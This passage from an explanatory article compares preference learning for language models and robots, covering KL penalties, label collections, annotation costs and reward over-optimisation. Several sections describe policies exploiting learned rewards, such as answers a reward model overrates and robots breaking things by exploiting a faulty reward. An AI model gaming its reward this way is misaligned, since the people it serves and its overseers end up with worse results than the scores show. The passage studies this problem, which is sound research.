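Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the new policy is 20 times as likely as the old one to give an answer, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the new policy's own answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

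D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward model's score, is 0 if the new policy is identical to the starting model, and large if the new policy often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. Absurd answers that the reward model overrates are usually of this kind. If the starting model would give such an answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives it loses 13.8β points, where β is the weight of the penalty. Meta's researchers found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced the number of answers that scored well with the reward model but badly with people.

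Early robot work did not penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Christiano and colleagues started with random weights in 2017, so such a penalty would have rewarded the robot for moving randomly. Their algorithm, TRPO, did limit how far each update could move the policy, and many robot projects now use PPO, which has a similar limit. But as *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) explains, these methods measure the distance from the latest policy. Many small updates can therefore still move the policy far from where it started.

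Robot developers who start with a pretrained vision-language-action model can keep the fine-tuned policy close to it. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA, in a simulator and penalised it for moving away from a frozen version trained on demonstrations. After a million steps it succeeded 93% of the time in familiar scenes and 77% in altered ones, compared with 75% and 64% for PPO without the penalty. PPO without the penalty needed two million steps to reach about the same level.

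This is good evidence that a reference policy speeds up training, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents a robot from exploiting a faulty reward. The reward came from the simulator's measure of task progress, so there was no learned reward to exploit. The researchers also gradually reduced the penalty to zero by step 300,000.

Their penalty also reverses the KL divergence used for language models, giving D_KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's actions. This matters when a robot learns a new behaviour. If the reference policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and the new policy takes it half the time, otherwise acting as before, the language-model divergence is 3.9 and the reversed one is 0.69. The reversed penalty mainly protects old skills and does less to discourage new behaviour.

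Other robot methods use the idea more loosely. *RL Token* (2026) keeps the robot's actions close to those a pretrained model proposes. During training it sometimes hides the proposal from the new policy so that the policy doesn't simply copy it. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) learns a preference score from human interventions and uses it to steer a frozen policy. The same KL penalty motivates this method, but in practice the method only approximates the penalty.

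### When the pretrained robot cannot do the task

The larger remaining difference is what the pretrained model can already do. A pretrained language model can attempt almost any prompt. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that PI0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, never succeeded at putting a cube on a plate with their robot arm, so they needed 100 demonstrations before they could start learning from preferences.

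They then wanted the arm to do things that the policy hardly ever did, such as lifting the cube much higher on the way. A strong penalty would have prevented this. Their method instead moves the policy in rounds:

1. The robot makes 30 to 50 attempts, and the user selects the ones she likes best.
2. One branch of the policy trains on the selected attempts, and another trains on all successful attempts so far.
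3. The program exaggerates the difference between the two branches:

new probability ∝ p(τ) × [p⁺(τ) / p(τ)]ʷ

Here τ is a trajectory, p is its probability under the second branch, p⁺ is its probability under the first, and w sets the strength of the exaggeration. If high lifts make up 10% of successful attempts and 20% of the selected ones, then with w = 3, high lifts make up 56% of the next round. Some of these lifts will be higher than any in the previous round, so the user has something new to select.

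After three rounds of 50 attempts, the real arm lifted the cube to 19.8 cm instead of 10.7 cm. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, pushing the policy further, outside the pretrained model's range, reduced success by 20–30%. Selection in the simulated tests was based on measurable quantities such as speed and height, so these results don't show how well the method works when people judge something harder to measure.

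### How many labels each field has

For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which implies between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. When the researchers mixed these comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the comparisons from each prompt together. This fits the earlier point that the pairs in a ranking are partly redundant.

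More recent collections include the public votes in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which RoboArena was modelled on. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The table compares these collections with the robot and driving projects from earlier sections.

| Project | Year | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Rankings of 4–9 answers for 33,000 prompts |
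| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| *Chatbot Arena* | To January 2024 | About 240,000 votes |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 2025 | 40,476 pairs, each with 3–5 annotators |
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 700 comparisons per simulated robot |
| RoboArena | 2025 | 612 comparisons |
| WOD-E2E | 2025 | About 5,950 ratings |
| DriveJudge | 2026 | 33,577 clips judged reasonable or not |

The largest public collections of text comparisons now rely heavily on machine judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, in which language models do most of the judging, guided by human checks. Some newer projects use far fewer pairs. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, draws on about 109,000 public pairs and trains its judge on 55,000 of them.

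Even for text, preference data remain scarce in many languages other than English, so the French government built the public voting site described in *compar:IA* (2026). The shortage is worse in robotics, and *Robometer* cites the scarcity of human preference labels as a reason for generating comparisons from recordings.

### Reading answers and watching videos

A typical pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference* has two answers of about 1,700 characters each and 2,600 characters of earlier conversation. Reading these roughly 1,000 words would take more than four minutes at an assumed 240 words a minute. Annotators could also look up facts online and had to write a short reason for their choice. In contrast, people took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short robot clips and 12 to 16 seconds to compare two whole trajectories of a robot arm.

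Judging text can also require more knowledge. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code, whereas almost anyone can see that a robot has dropped a cup. But an annotator can see a chatbot's entire answer, while part of a robot's movement may be hidden from the camera.

It is hard to say which field gets more reliable labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In the text dataset used by *ResponseRank* (2025), 26% of the annotations were ties. Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, but they kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely. The 98% agreement on simulated left turns also came after filtering, so neither of these high figures shows how often ordinary people would agree.

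### Reusing old comparisons

Any language model can take a comparison of two answers as input, so existing comparisons are easy to reuse. Meta's researchers added 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets to their own and saw no harm to the reward model. *RightDiff* trains partly on the annotations that Wang and colleagues collected.

Old comparisons become less useful as a chatbot improves, because its new answers differ from those in the data. Meta collected new comparisons every week, including some on the latest model's answers before each new round of training. Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject lists the cost of collection and the need for labels on the current model's answers as the two main challenges. Robot developers face both problems too, and new robot trajectories take longer to produce than new chatbot answers.

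*Robometer* shows that one reward model can judge task progress for 21 kinds of robot. Preferences about how to do a task transfer less well. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) studies policies that follow requests about where to grasp an object or how to move around an obstacle. On a new task, a policy trained with labels for these preferences still followed the requests but often failed at the task. After further training on unlabelled demonstrations of the new task, it succeeded more often but followed the requests less well.

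The proposed solution is to train a recogniser on the old tasks, freeze it and use it to label the new demonstrations. When given several preferences at once, the resulting policy followed them 93.8% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the baselines. The new demonstrations still have to contain the behaviour that people want, so the method reduces labelling but not robot time.

### Too much optimisation

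The best-known error in language-model training is *over-optimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, then optimised answers against the smaller models.

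The simplest way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. The KL divergence from the original policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score changed by

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the gain peaks at 0.83 with the best of about 43 answers. It is back to zero with the best of about 180,000, because by then the selection mostly finds answers that the small model overrates. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d in the bracket, but the score again rises and then falls.

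Although the KL penalty is popular, in this experiment it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods like direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model, so leaving the reward model out doesn't avoid the problem.

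Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01, the gain is at most 2.5σ for a thousand comparisons and 4.5σ for a million, so more data help slowly. The allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which suggests keeping it small when there are only a few hundred. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted pattern closely, though a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels.

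The formula may also help explain why robots need so little data. A simulated robot learned to walk from 700 comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues found that text reward models were barely better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000. Text comparisons are spread over thousands of unrelated prompts, but those for a walking robot all concern one task, so p is close to 1 and a thousand comparisons would allow a gain of 3.9σ. This is only an analogy, because the theory assumes a single choice between independent answers.

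Accuracy on held-out comparisons is not directly comparable between the two fields. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 63% of new comparisons correctly overall, with 81% accuracy where people saw a significant difference and 55% on near-ties, yet it helped train successively better chatbots. Tien and colleagues' reward models predicted over 92% of comparisons correctly, but the robots trained with them failed. Meta's pairs were often close in quality, its policy started from a capable model and stayed near it, and Meta collected new labels every week.

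### Bad answers and bad movements

A robot that exploits its reward may break something before a developer can intervene, whereas a developer can usually discard a language model's padded or false answer before anyone acts on it and causes harm. Leike and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to avoid irreversible side effects unless its reward covers them. They add that some tasks leave more room for damage than others. For example, choosing music for someone is safer than cleaning her room.

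Dangerous examples are also easier to collect for text than for driving, because annotators can read harmful answers without anyone getting hurt, while a driving company can't ask people to provoke near-collisions. Meta told its safety annotators to write prompts that might provoke harmful answers. As a result, both answers were unsafe in 35% of its safety comparisons, and only one was unsafe in another 18%.

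Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two can conflict. It also left out any pair in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. DROPJ's separate question about whether a clip is safe serves a similar purpose for driving.

### Machine judges and checkable success

In both fields, machines now make many of the comparisons. Some of *RightDiff*'s data comes from inserting bugs into working programs and labelling the correct version as preferred. PRIMT similarly spoils one important step in a robot trajectory. Machine judges have weaknesses in both fields. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, an older judge, tends to prefer its own answers, while judges of robots have learned mostly from footage of people.

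The other common development is to reward success directly when a program can check it. A language model is rewarded for a correct answer to a maths problem or for code that passes its tests, and a robot is rewarded when a classifier recognises that the task is complete. Checking code may take a fraction of a second, whereas a robot has to perform the whole task before the classifier can check it. Human preferences remain useful for qualities the check doesn't measure, as with the bell-pressing robot. For text, Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story.

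The contrast between text and robots no longer holds when language models act as agents. An agent that sends emails or deletes files takes many steps, can't always undo them, and may need an expensive restart. Leike and colleagues describe a single robot arm as more constrained than an agent with a web browser. Aouad and colleagues expect over-optimisation to get worse as agents run for longer. Experience from robotics may be a better guide to such agents than early work on chatbots.

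### Whether robots cost more

The table shows the cost of a single comparison, to test the common assumption that preference learning costs more for robots than for language models. It counts only human time, at the $15 an hour paid to annotators in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). The figures are based on someone standing by during each physical run, spending 30 seconds on the reset and watching the two videos one after the other.

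| What people compare | Producing both | Judging | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short simulated clips | 0 s | 4 s | 2 cents |
| Two 20-second robot runs | 100 s | 40 s | 58 cents |
| Two 60-second robot runs | 180 s | 120 s | $1.25 |
| Two long chatbot answers | 0 s | 250 s | $1.04 |

On these assumptions, a label for a simulated robot costs far less than a label for a long text, and a label for a physical robot costs about the same as one for a long text. The figures understate the cost of robotics labels because they exclude the robot itself, and the cost of text labels because they exclude the higher pay of specialist annotators. Using each robot run in several comparisons would lower the cost per label.

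The argument that preference learning is more expensive for robots than for language models is much stronger when the cost is measured per task. A chatbot can apply what it learned from old comparisons to a prompt that nobody has labelled. In the experiments by Rho and colleagues, a robot arm needed 150 labelled attempts to learn to lift a cube higher and another 150 to learn to work faster. At 20 seconds per attempt and 30 per reset, each set takes about two hours and costs $31 in labour, not counting the original 100 demonstrations. That is cheap for one behaviour, but a household robot would need thousands of behaviours.

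The cost per useful policy is harder to compare. Reading the answers in Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 35,000 hours and cost roughly half a million dollars at the same wage, excluding earlier conversation turns. The robot projects cost far less, but they produced policies for one task or a few, while Meta produced a general assistant. Nobody has trained a comparably general robot mainly on human preferences, so the cost of doing so is unknown. It will depend largely on how many labels for one task help with the next.
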